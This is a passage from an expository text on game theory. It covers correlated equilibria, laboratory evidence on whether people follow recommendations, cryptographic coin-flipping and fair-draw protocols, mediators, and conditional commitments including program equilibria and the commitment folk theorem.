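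−2 · p_RF − 10 · p_RR ≥ 0,

and since probabilities can't be negative, both must be zero. Player 2's constraint likewise makes p_FR and p_RR zero. All the probability is then on mutual fighting, which gives (2,2). Acceptance before the draw leads to the same two inequalities, because each player has only two actions.

If player 1 leads, her constraint disappears but player 2's remains, so he always fights. She then gets 2 by fighting and 0 by relinquishing, so no commitment can get her more than 2. The coin toss that gives (5,5) violates both players' constraints, so both have to be bound.

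The table gives the highest payoff that both players can get at once in four of the games. The first column of numbers is for Nash equilibria, in which the players choose independently.

| Game | Independent choices | Free to disobey | Accept before the draw | One leader commits | Everyone commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken with a −9 collision | 2.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Duffy and Feltovich's Chicken | 5.4 | 6.43 | 6.43 | 6.43 | 7 |
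| Moulin and Vial's game | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Fight-or-relinquish | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

### Do people follow recommendations?

The constraints make obeying the mediator best for a player who expects the others to obey, but they don't ensure that she will expect this. Everyone ignoring the mediator is also an equilibrium, because a recommendation that nobody else follows gives a player no useful information. Which equilibrium people settle on is an empirical question.

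Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, tested a version of Chicken in which private recommendations would give each player about 31 points if both followed them, compared with 20 in the mixed equilibrium. Subjects followed the recommendations roughly 80% of the time and earned well over 20 points, but less than 31. They followed the correlated equilibrium when they played against robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects who disobeyed when playing with humans did so because they doubted the other person would obey, not out of spite or a sense of fairness.

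Duffy and Feltovich varied the lottery itself. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played the Chicken game with the 5.4 mixed equilibrium for 40 rounds against changing partners. In 20 of the rounds they received private recommendations. The instructions gave the lottery's probabilities and said that following was optional. Each subject saw one of four lotteries:

| Lottery | Payoff if both obey | Correlated equilibrium? | Rate of obeying | Rate if subjects ignored the advice | Both obeyed | Actual payoff |
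|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided outcomes and mutual swerving, 1/3 each | 6.33 | yes | 73% | 53% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin between the one-sided outcomes | 6 | yes | 67% | 50% | 45% | 5.65 |
| One-sided outcomes, with a collision 1/5 of the time | 4.8 | yes | 54% | 48% | 27% | 5.18 |
| Mutual swerving 4/5 of the time | 6.8 | no | 60% | 58% | 38% | 5.35 |

The fifth column assumes that subjects played the mixed equilibrium regardless of what they heard. Subjects clearly responded to the first two lotteries. They nearly ignored the one with the highest promised payoff, which is the only one that fails the constraints, so they weren't just doing what the experimenter seemed to want. They also made little use of the lottery with collisions, although it satisfies them. Subjects seem to obey only when a lottery is a correlated equilibrium and also gives them more than they would get without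 it.

The last two columns are discouraging for anyone relying on players to obey voluntarily. Even with the best of the four lotteries, both players obeyed only about half the time. Subjects averaged 5.39 without recommendations. The coin produced less than half of its predicted improvement over that average, and the first lottery produced almost none. The differences in payoff between the four lotteries were not statistically significant.

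*Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) later compared a public coin with a private lottery in a Chicken game where both were worth 14 to each player if everyone obeyed. Subjects followed the coin 78% of the time and the lottery 72%, which is not a significant difference. But those told to swerve obeyed the coin significantly more often, 88% against 75%. Under the coin, a player who dares when told to swerve expects to lose 9 points, because she knows the other player has been told to dare. Under the private lottery, she expects to lose only 3.

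In the Chicken game with the −9 collision, the winner of the toss should dare only if the loser will swerve at least five times in six, or about 83% of the time. Daring is still the better choice at the 88% that Bone and colleagues observed. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, subjects assigned to swerve did so 78% of the time, and at that rate the winner should swerve too. A loser facing a −9 collision would probably be more careful than a student facing a payoff of zero, but the calculation shows that a modest amount of disobedience can defeat a coin toss that is self-enforcing in theory.

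People who design such arrangements can also misjudge what players will do when they are free to disobey. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024), subjects wrote recommendation lotteries for robots that obeyed only when it was in their interest. Within five attempts, 79% found the best fair lottery for the battle of the sexes, but only 37% did for the prisoner's dilemma. Many kept recommending cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although the robots would never follow that advice because defecting is strictly dominant. In two versions of Chicken, over 90% found some lottery that the robots would obey, but most of them recommended mutual swerving less often than they could have without the robots disobeying.

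Asking people to bind themselves before the draw did not work better. Georgalos and colleagues offered subjects the three-outcome lottery in Moulin and Vial's game, at £1 a point. Both members of a pair accepted in only 31 of 480 cases, and acceptance fell over time. When both refused, most pairs went on to play (A, X) for £3 each. When no game was involved, 71% of choices favoured the same lottery over a sure £3, so risk aversion doesn't explain the refusals. The figure was still 66% when a partner's payment also depended on the draw, so dislike of unequal results doesn't explain them either.

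The more likely reason is that accepting was risky unless the other player accepted too. A player who accepted alone was bound to the draw while her partner was free to play A or X, and her expected payoff was only £1.67. Accepting was worthwhile only if she thought her partner would accept at least two times in three, and in the experiment individuals accepted less than a quarter of the time. A promise that takes effect only once both players have made it would remove this risk, because a player who made it alone would be no worse off than if she had refused.

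## Drawing the lottery so that no player can bias it

Players who have committed to a lottery still need someone to draw it, and each of them would gain by tampering with the draw. In the seaway dispute, the lottery with expected payoffs (5,2) gives (8,−1) with probability 2/3 and (−1,8) with probability 1/3. Each percentage point of probability that player 1 shifts from (−1,8) to (8,−1) raises her expected payoff by 0.09 and lowers player 2's by the same amount.

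### Whom the players have to trust

The simplest method is to let a mediator make the draw. The players can't tell from a single draw whether the mediator used the agreed probabilities, because a bribed mediator and an honest one can both announce (8,−1). If the mediator gives private recommendations, the players also have to trust it to keep them secret. In the definition Mitsche and colleagues use, everyone knows the mediator's method, but only the mediator knows its random numbers. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) studies a mediator that the players need to trust less because it makes no random draw. The players send it private messages, and it uses a fixed rule to turn them into a public announcement.

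If the players use a public random source, such as next Saturday's state lottery, they don't have to trust a mediator, but they do have to trust that nobody involved can influence or predict the numbers. They have to write down in advance which source they will use and what each number means. Otherwise the loser can argue afterwards that they meant a different lottery or a different digit.

The players can also make the draw themselves with a jointly controlled lottery, which protects each player even if all the others cheat.

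### Adding numbers

The players first choose a whole number m and decide which outcome each number from 0 to m − 1 stands for. Each player then secretly picks one of these numbers. When everyone has picked, they reveal their numbers and add them up. The remainder after dividing the sum by m (the sum modulo m) determines the outcome.

For the lottery behind (5,2), the players can use m = 3, with remainders 0 and 1 standing for (8,−1) and remainder 2 for (−1,8):

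| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 0** | 8, −1 | 8, −1 | −1, 8 |
| **Player 1 picks 1** | 8, −1 | −1, 8 | 8, −1 |
| **Player 1 picks 2** | −1, 8 | 8, −1 | 8, −1 |

Every row and every column contains (8,−1) twice and (−1,8) once. So if either player picks each number with probability 1/3, player 1 gets 8 with probability 2/3, whatever number the other player picks.

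In general, suppose one honest player picks her number x uniformly from 0 to m − 1, and let s be the sum of everyone else's numbers. For any remainder k, exactly one x makes x + s leave remainder k when divided by m, namely k − s modulo m. She picks that number with probability 1/m whatever s is, so every remainder has probability 1/m. This holds even if all the other players work together.

A player who doesn't randomise puts only herself at risk. If player 1 always picks 0 and player 2 notices, he can pick 2 and get 8 every time.

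Kalai and colleagues use a continuous version to prove their folk theorem. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the players keep the fractional part of the sum. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability. In principle this can produce irrational probabilities, which no finite set of tickets can. People can write down only finitely many digits, but Kalai and colleagues show that a finite version works for any lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n.

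### Sealing the numbers

The proof assumes that the honest player's number is independent of the others' sum. This fails if player 2 sees her number before picking his own, because he can then choose the remainder himself. Players in the same room can prevent this with sealed envelopes. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract for two people who each want an indivisible item, such as custody of a child, which is worth 3 to whoever gets it and 2 to the other. Each submits a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. Player 1 gets the item if the numbers match, and player 2 gets it if they don't. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of 2.5 by choosing 1 or 2 with equal probability.

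Players who are far apart can use a cryptographic commitment, which hides the sender's number from the recipient until the sender reveals it and prevents the sender from changing it in the meantime. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) introduced the problem with Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car.

In Blum's method, Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks a number x and sends Bob only the remainder of x² after division by n. Four numbers below n give this remainder when squared and divided by n. The Jacobi symbol, which is quick to calculate, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses which it is for x. Alice then reveals x, and Bob wins if he guessed correctly.

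A small example shows why neither player can cheat. Let n = 3 × 7 = 21, and suppose Alice picks 2 and sends 4. The numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 4 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The label is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16, so Bob cannot infer the label from the 4. If he correctly guesses −1, Alice could try to cheat by claiming that she had picked 5. But 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7 are the factors of 21, and in general anyone who knows two such numbers with different labels can factor n. Alice can therefore cheat only if she can factor n, which is easy for 21 but not for a product of two 80-digit primes. Blum assumed that a thousand of the best supercomputers of 1980 would need more than five years to factor nearly any such product. Mathematicians have since factored numbers of that length, so players today would need longer ones.

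Bob could cheat by choosing primes of the wrong kind, for which all four roots have the same label. Alice guards against this by choosing a label for each of 80 squares and asking him for a root with that label. An n made from such primes would pass this test with a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰.

A common modern way to commit to a number uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Player 1 adds a long random string to the end of her number and sends the code for the combined text. Player 2 replies openly with his number. Player 1 then reveals her number and the string, and Player 2 checks that they produce the same code. Without the random string, he could compute the codes for 0, 1 and 2 and see which one matched.

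With two players, only one needs to seal her number. If both do, a player might copy the other's sealed message without knowing what it contains, and later copy the opening too. With m = 2 the numbers would then always match. The multi-player protocols in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) therefore use commitments that nobody can copy or adapt in this way.

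### Checking the draw afterwards

If the players sign their messages, anyone can later reconstruct the draw. Blum sets out a procedure for a judge, who could be a computer program. The judge collects the signed messages, tests n, checks that the square of the number Alice revealed matches the one she sent, and works out who won. A player whose messages are inconsistent loses the case.

Such a record matters even when the players trust each other to compute the lottery correctly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that courts and reputations can hardly enforce a promise unless others can see afterwards whether the player kept it. If player 1 promises to play her part in a lottery and then takes the outcome worth 8, others can't tell from her action alone whether the lottery selected that outcome, but they can check it against a public random source or a signed coin toss.

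### Refusing to finish

A player can't change her number once it is sealed, but she can refuse to reveal it. As soon as Bob has guessed, Alice knows who won, and Bob doesn't. If she has lost, she may hang up and claim that the connection failed.

The damage from a refusal depends on what happens next. Suppose the players of fight-or-relinquish toss a coin for who fights, and the agreement lapses if someone refuses to finish. If player 1 opens last and refuses whenever she has lost, she averages 6 and player 2 averages 1, the same as if she had promised nothing and always fought. If the players of the seaway lottery instead draw once more after a refusal, the player who opens last can refuse after losing and get a second chance. Opening last then raises player 1's probability of winning from 2/3 to 8/9, or player 2's from 1/3 to 5/9.

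Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that revealing the result gradually, so that nobody is ever far ahead, can reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose two players exchange messages for r rounds and always agree on the result if both are honest. If one quits, the other must still settle alone on heads or tails. Then at least one player can quit early in a way that shifts the other's probability of heads by at least 1/(8r + 2) from one half. For ten rounds, that is about 1.2 percentage points.

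The proof uses each player's fallback, the result she would settle on if the other quit at that moment. Before the first message the fallbacks are independent, so if both are fair they agree only half the time. After the last message they always agree. So at some point in between, one player's fallback must predict the final result better than the other's does. She can look at hers and, if she dislikes it, quit before the other's becomes as accurate. Cleve lists 4r + 1 strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias reaches the limit, so at least one of them does too. The quitter needs no more computing power than an honest player, so better encryption doesn't help. A similar limit applies to larger groups if half of the players may be dishonest.

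Cleve also describes a way to make the bias small. The players toss many coins in sequence and use the majority result. If one quits, the other replaces the missing tosses with her own. Spoiling one toss matters only if the others are tied, which happens about 8% of the time with 100 other tosses and 0.8% with 10,000. Over r rounds, the bias shrinks like 1/√r, more slowly than the 1/r in Cleve's limit. Cryptographers took over twenty years to find a protocol that matches the limit.

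#### Treating refusal as a loss

Players who can bind themselves have a much simpler remedy: they can agree that anyone who refuses to finish gets the result she likes least. Alice can still change the result by hanging up, but only in Bob's favour. Chung and colleagues point out that Blum's original notion of fairness required only this, and that two players can achieve it despite Cleve's limit, which concerns bias in either direction.

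The rule works only if the players can prove who refused. Bob wins if Alice appears to have hung up, so he has a reason to claim that her last message never arrived. To resolve this, Blum has a judge order the players to complete the toss. Chung and colleagues have the players post their messages on a public board, such as a blockchain (a shared online record that no single participant can alter), where everyone can see who is late.

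With more players, one may refuse in order to help another. Suppose two players have bet on heads and two on tails, and a refusal counts as a loss for the refuser's side. One of the heads players could secretly collude with the tails players and refuse whenever heads comes up. He loses his bet, but they win theirs and can compensate him. Chung and colleagues prove that no protocol prevents such schemes when each side has at least two backers and all but one of the players may collude. If only one player backs heads, their protocol prevents such schemes by having her open first, before anyone knows the result, and declaring heads if any other player then refuses.

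If colluding players can't compensate each other, a scheme has to benefit every one of them, so one backer from each side can toss Blum's coin for everybody. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) announced work that provides game-theoretically fair draws with unequal probabilities even when most players are dishonest. Earlier protocols for dishonest majorities assumed that each player wants only one of the possible results. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, study the more general case of arbitrary preferences, which is closer to a lottery over several outcomes that players rank differently.

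#### Deposits and outside sources

The players can instead put down deposits. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) describes protocols in which a player who quits after learning the result pays a penalty fixed in advance, enforced by the Bitcoin network. The penalty has to outweigh what the loser could gain by refusing. In fight-or-relinquish, where refusal brings back the fight, it must be worth more than 2. In the seaway lottery, if refusal leads to a new draw, player 1 would exchange a certain −1 for an expected 5, so her deposit must be worth more than 6. These amounts are measured in utility rather than money, and a rich player may hardly notice a sum that would ruin someone else. Deposits also exclude players who can't afford to lock up the money.

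An outside random source avoids the problem because no player has to do anything to reveal the result. The players could guard against a corrupt source by adding their own sealed numbers to its number. But if they open their numbers after the source's number appears, the last to open can again refuse. Opening them earlier removes any gain from refusing, but lets anyone who controls the source choose the result.

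Players could also arrange to learn the result at the same instant, as people in one room do when they turn over cards together. *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, by Lepinski, Micali and colleagues, achieves this for any number of dishonest players by combining cryptography with assumptions about the physical channels between all the players.

### When a public draw is not enough

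All these draws are public, so every player learns the whole outcome. This does no harm if everyone is bound, because nobody can act on what she learns. A public draw can then achieve every payoff profile in the feasible set.

If players remain free to choose their actions, they will follow the result of a public draw only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game, because they all have the same information. A public draw can give them only weighted averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs, while private recommendations can give more, as they do in Duffy and Feltovich's Chicken. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) uses a version in which both drivers get 4 if they both swerve and 0 if they collide, while a driver who dares alone gets 5 and the other gets 1. A fair public coin toss between the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves gives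 each an expected payoff of 3. A mediator who picks each of the three collision-free outcomes with probability one third, and privately tells each driver what to do, gives each 3⅓. A driver told to swerve expects 2.5 from either action, so has nothing to gain by daring instead.

Two players can't replace this mediator by ordinary conversation, because both hear every message. But Bárány (1992) proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* that four or more players can draw an outcome by talking among themselves, with each learning only her own part. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024) set out the steps in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*. The players assign tickets to the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. One player picks a ticket and another picks a secret rearrangement of all the tickets. Together these choices determine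 the ticket used, so neither player controls or knows it. The players then pass each other scrambled pieces of information from which each can work out only her own action. After the opening choices, two players send every message separately, so if one of them lies, the two versions don't match.

This method needs no cryptography, but it needs private channels and at least four participants, so two drivers would have to recruit two helpers. It also assumes that only one participant cheats at a time. To give the others good reason to continue after catching a cheat, Laclau and colleagues have the participants run eleven versions of the conversation side by side. If necessary, the participants use a version in which the cheat sends no messages.

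Dodis and colleagues need only the two players, whom they call the preparer and the chooser. For Chicken, the preparer shuffles the three pairs of recommendations, encrypts each recommendation separately and sends the list to the chooser. He picks a pair without being able to read it, re-encrypts the preparer's half so that she can't recognise its position, and sends that half back. She decrypts it to learn her recommendation. She then reveals the chooser's halves of all three pairs in their shuffled order, and he reads the one he picked. At the first two steps, the players also prove that they have followed the rules, without revealing their secrets. The exchange takes five messages.

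The protocol works only if the players cannot break the encryption, and a player can refuse to finish it. The preparer learns her recommendation first and can stop if it is "swerve". The chooser is then supposed to punish her by daring, which holds her to at most 1, less than the 2.5 she would expect by continuing. But if she dares too, he gets 0 instead of the 1 he would get by swerving, so she may doubt that he would carry out the punishment.

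*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) gives a variant that avoids such empty threats for some correlated equilibria. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (2013), prove that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. The drivers could make the threat credible by binding themselves to carry it out, but then they could also bind themselves to swerve and get 4 each.

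## Binding the players and making it worth their while to sign

A fair draw helps only if the players follow the result. In fight-or-relinquish, the coin toss is worth 5 to each player, but a player may refuse to sign beforehand, since always fighting gets her 6 on average if the other has promised to obey the coin whatever happens. After the toss, the loser may break the agreement and fight to get 2 instead of 0.

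A penalty can deter the loser from reneging, or the players can give up control of their actions before the toss. Neither measure gets players to sign, so the agreement must also leave a player who stays out worse off than one who joins.

### Penalties for breaking the agreement

Like the deposit that makes players finish the draw, a penalty works if it costs the loser more than 2. A court can impose it because it can compare what she did with a public or signed draw. The court could not enforce a promise to randomise privately and fight with probability 5/8, so a shared draw makes enforcement easier as well as raising the payoffs.

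*Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018) assumes a penalty that every player likes less than any outcome of the game, such as an enormous fine on everybody. An enforcer who fines everybody doesn't have to work out who broke the agreement, but a winner who kept it is then fined for the loser's breach. Fines also fail if the loser has no assets to take, or if nobody can observe what she did.

### A mediator that acts for the players

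A mediator needs no penalties if the players let it choose their actions. Each player decides whether to delegate to the mediator or act for herself, and the mediator announces in advance what it will do in every case. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare this to traffic in which some drivers let a navigation system pick their routes and others choose their own.

In fight-or-relinquish, the mediator can announce that it will toss the coin if both players delegate, and will fight on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then becomes a third action:

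| | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 delegates** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Delegating is always better than relinquishing and never worse than fighting. If both players delegate, each gets 5 instead of the 2 she would get by fighting. A player who delegates alone gets the same payoff as if she had fought. In the experiment by Georgalos and colleagues, by contrast, accepting the lottery alone left a player worse off than refusing it, which may be why so few accepted.

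For the arrangement to work, the mediator must not follow the coin when only one player has delegated. Otherwise, the other player could refuse to delegate, always fight and get 6. The players must also be unable to take back control, or the loser would do so after the toss.

The players are still in equilibrium if both refuse and fight, since neither gains by delegating alone. Tewolde and colleagues note that the same is true of mediators in other social dilemmas. But in fight-or-relinquish, even a small chance that the other player will delegate makes delegating the better choice.

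### Promises that depend on other promises

Players can protect themselves without a mediator if each makes her promise conditional on the other's. An ordinary contract does this by taking effect only when both parties have signed. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple who face a prisoner's dilemma and can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side's lawyer is also flexible and is otherwise aggressive. Whatever one spouse does, the other can do no better than to hire a flexible lawyer, and if both hire one, they cooperate.

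Players can make similar promises by submitting computer programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects.

In fight-or-relinquish, a player can promise: "I will join the lottery if you make this same promise, and otherwise I will fight." If player 2 has made this promise, player 1 has the following options:

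| Player 1's choice | What player 2 must do | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same promise | Join the lottery | 5 |
| Make the same promise, but try to bias the draw | Join the lottery | 5 |
| Promise to join only a lottery that favours her | Fight | at most 2 |
| Promise nothing and fight | Fight | 2 |
| Promise nothing and relinquish | Fight | 0 |
| Promise nothing and choose at random | Fight | between 0 and 2 |

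The second row assumes a jointly controlled lottery, which player 1 cannot bias alone. Her best choice is to make the same promise, and once she has made it, she can't fight after losing. The same reasoning holds for player 2, and for any biased coin that gives both players more than 2 on average.

Conditional promises can conflict or leave the outcome undetermined if they refer to what the other player does instead of what he promises. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and a promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's action, the promises don't determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, they can't both keep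 their promises.

Nigel Howard tried to avoid such circles in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy of promises, each responding to promises on the level below. Kalai and colleagues' simpler solution lets a player's commitment device, which could be a contract, a lawyer or a program, respond to the other player's device but not to the action that device selects. A shop can promise to undercut the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, because both shops can read that price before either works out what to charge. The lottery promise above is safe for the same reason, since applying it only requires checking whether the two promises have the same wording.

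This solution requires each device to have access to the other's instructions, so a secret instruction to one side's lawyer can't influence the other side's lawyer in the same way. Conditional promises that everyone can see may also harm people outside the agreement. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none can win customers by charging less, so they can all keep prices at the level a monopolist would choose.

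### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional promises can support almost any lottery in a two-player game. The exception is a lottery that gives a player less than she could get by staying out. A correlated strategy γ is individually rational if, for each player i,

u_i(γ) ≥ min_{σ_−i} max_{σ_i} u_i(σ_i, σ_−i),

where σ_i is a mixed strategy for player i and σ_−i is one for her opponent. On the right-hand side, the opponent chooses the mix that is worst for her, and she responds as well as she can. The result is the least that he can hold her to.

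In fight-or-relinquish this minimum is 2, the same as the equilibrium payoff, but in other games it can be lower. In Luce and Raiffa's battle of the sexes, the woman can hold the man to 0.2 by going to the fight with probability 0.4, which makes him indifferent between the fight and the ballet. But he gets at least 1 in both equilibria in which they go out together.

The commitment folk theorem states that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of voluntary commitment devices such that, for every individually rational correlated strategy, the game of choosing devices from this set has a Nash equilibrium with the same expected payoffs. "Voluntary" means that a player can still choose any action without making a promise, and the other player's device can't react to which action she chose. In fight-or-relinquish, the theorem covers the payoffs in the triangle with corners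 (2,2), (2,8) and (8,2).

No equilibrium with voluntary devices can give a player less than her individually rational minimum. If she stays out, the other player's device can't respond to her action, so she faces a fixed mixed strategy. Her best response to it gives her at least that minimum.

An earlier theorem by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai covered only single outcomes that improve on an equilibrium without randomisation. Fight-or-relinquish has no such outcome, so it needs the lotteries that the newer theorem allows.

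#### How the proof works

Each player fills in a form with a lottery over the outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. She can leave the lottery blank if she doesn't want to commit. If both players name the same lottery, their devices use the two numbers for a jointly controlled lottery and play the outcome it selects. Otherwise each player's device plays her fallback action.

To support a lottery, both players name it and pick their numbers uniformly at random. Each also draws her fallback action from the mixed strategy that holds the other player to his minimum. A player can't change the lottery's probabilities by picking her number differently, and changing only her fallback action has no effect because the devices never use it. If she names another lottery or leaves the entry blank, she faces the other player's fallback and gets at most her minimum. Since the lottery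 is individually rational, she cannot gain from any of these changes.

The random choice of fallback matters in a variant of fight-or-relinquish in which there are two styles of fighting:

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

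The trend setter does better in a fight if the styles differ, and the copier does better if they match. If the copier's fallback were always style A, the trend setter could refuse the lottery, fight in style B and get 3. She would still accept a fair coin toss, which is worth 5 to her, but not a lottery worth 2.5 that gives her the prize a quarter of the time. If the copier's fallback is instead to choose between the styles with equal probability, the trend setter can get only 2 by refusing, so she would accept the second lottery too.

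The devices in Kalai and colleagues' model cannot randomise, so the copier has to choose his fallback at random before he submits the form. If the trend setter's device could read that fallback, it could pick the other style. The proof prevents this by allowing only devices that follow the rule above. These devices compare the lotteries on the two forms but never choose one player's fallback in response to the other's.

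The theorem does not imply that the players will make a good agreement. In the battle of the sexes, the couple could both sign up to a lottery in which they miss each other 52% of the time and each expect a payoff of only 0.2. If just one player named a better lottery, the forms would no longer match, and the other's fallback would hold that player to the same 0.2. Kalai and colleagues suggest that players who can talk before signing will probably coordinate on one contract, as people do in real transactions.

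### Programs and shared random numbers

Tennenholtz's programs can also punish a player who submits the wrong code, but they support fewer payoffs. Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared randomness, players can get a payoff profile in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and they could reach it by mixing independently. This limits the players to 3.125 each in fight-or-relinquish.

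Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, Kalai and colleagues' devices can't randomise. They still reach 5 because Kalai and colleagues let the players choose their devices at random, whereas Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program. When a player writes a random number into her device, both devices can use it. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random seed in her program, so that the programs can combine the seeds and generate the same random sequence.

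The programs could also receive a shared random sequence from outside. Cooper and colleagues prove that any number of players can then reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more than the others can hold her to by randomizing independently. This includes profiles that require correlation.

Their programs also avoid a weakness of promises that require an exact copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, report an objection by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes that such promises are not robust to new contracts. If two players' programs do the same thing but differ in a single line, each will treat the other as a refusal, and both will punish.

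In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program for the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other player's program and copies its move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one of them cooperates immediately.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which may simulate two more. If ε is 0.1, the process finishes only one time in nine. Cooper and colleagues solve this by using the shared random sequence to set how many rounds the programs simulate, so that all the simulations stop together.

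Shared randomness also helps programs punish a defector at the same time. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can stop the third by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but one pirate can't do it alone.

Without shared randomness, the first pirate could submit a program that defects three quarters of the time. The other programs would each detect this in at most three quarters of runs, and not always in the same ones. Both would hire a lawyer at most 9 times in 16, so the first pirate would get at least 10.75 on average. If they punished by defecting instead, she would still get about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game.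 With shared randomness, the other two programs can punish together, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

### Refusals in larger groups

A shared draw can also make a punishment more severe. Suppose a smuggler chooses between two routes and receives a payoff of 1 if she gets through and 0 if she is stopped. Two guards can stop her, but only if both are on her route. If each guard tosses a separate coin to choose a route, they stop her a quarter of the time and her average payoff is 0.75, which is the lowest they can hold her to by choosing independently. If they share a coin that she can't see, they stop her half the time and her average payoff falls to 0.5. They could therefore get her to accept an agreement worth 0.6 by threatening to use the shared coin, but not by threatening to use separate ones.

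Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of players by allowing such punishments. The players who remain in the agreement use a jointly controlled lottery to choose how to punish the one who left. A profile is individually rational if it gives each player at least the payoff that the others could hold her to by punishing her in this way.

But several players might refuse together, and a Nash equilibrium rules out only refusals by one player at a time. Mediators can sometimes prevent joint refusals too. In the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, three players each get 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2. If a mediator contributes for all three when they all delegate, and for nobody otherwise, a player who stays out alone gets at most 1. Two who stay out together can get 1 each, or 1.5 for one and 0.5 for the other, so neither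 gets more than the 1.5 they would get by delegating.

Kalai and colleagues mention that Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz independently studied a similar device, looking for agreements that no coalition would want to leave. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz examine how much a mediator must know to support such agreements. They find a natural class of mediators that can make fair and efficient correlated outcomes stable against coalitions.

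In some games, no mediator can offer an agreement that every group of players would rather sign than reject. If three people decide by majority vote how to divide a prize of 12, any division gives some pair at most 8 in total. That pair can vote to share the whole prize so that both get more, and neither the third person nor a mediator acting for him can stop them. An agreement in such a game has to bind people before they can form a majority.

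### When players have private information

A player's choice of commitment device can reveal what she knows. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in each of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and Player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is where they live. They can't talk, and without commitments they can find the treasure at most two thirds of the time.

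They can always find it if each chooses between two devices. A "stubborn" device goes to its owner's home. A "flexible" device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. Each player picks the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home, and the flexible device otherwise.

These players want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extended the commitment folk theorem to games with private information, including those in which interests conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that the payoffs in Forges's theorem must be incentive compatible, meaning that no player can gain by having the others act as if that player's private information were different. Some efficient agreements fail this condition.

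DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with two countries disputing a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Suppose, for example, that country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and that war costs each side 0.1. Only country 2 knows its own strength. A weak country 2 would accept 0.2, but a strong one would accept no less than 0.6. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.2, which a strong country 2 would reject, leading to war.

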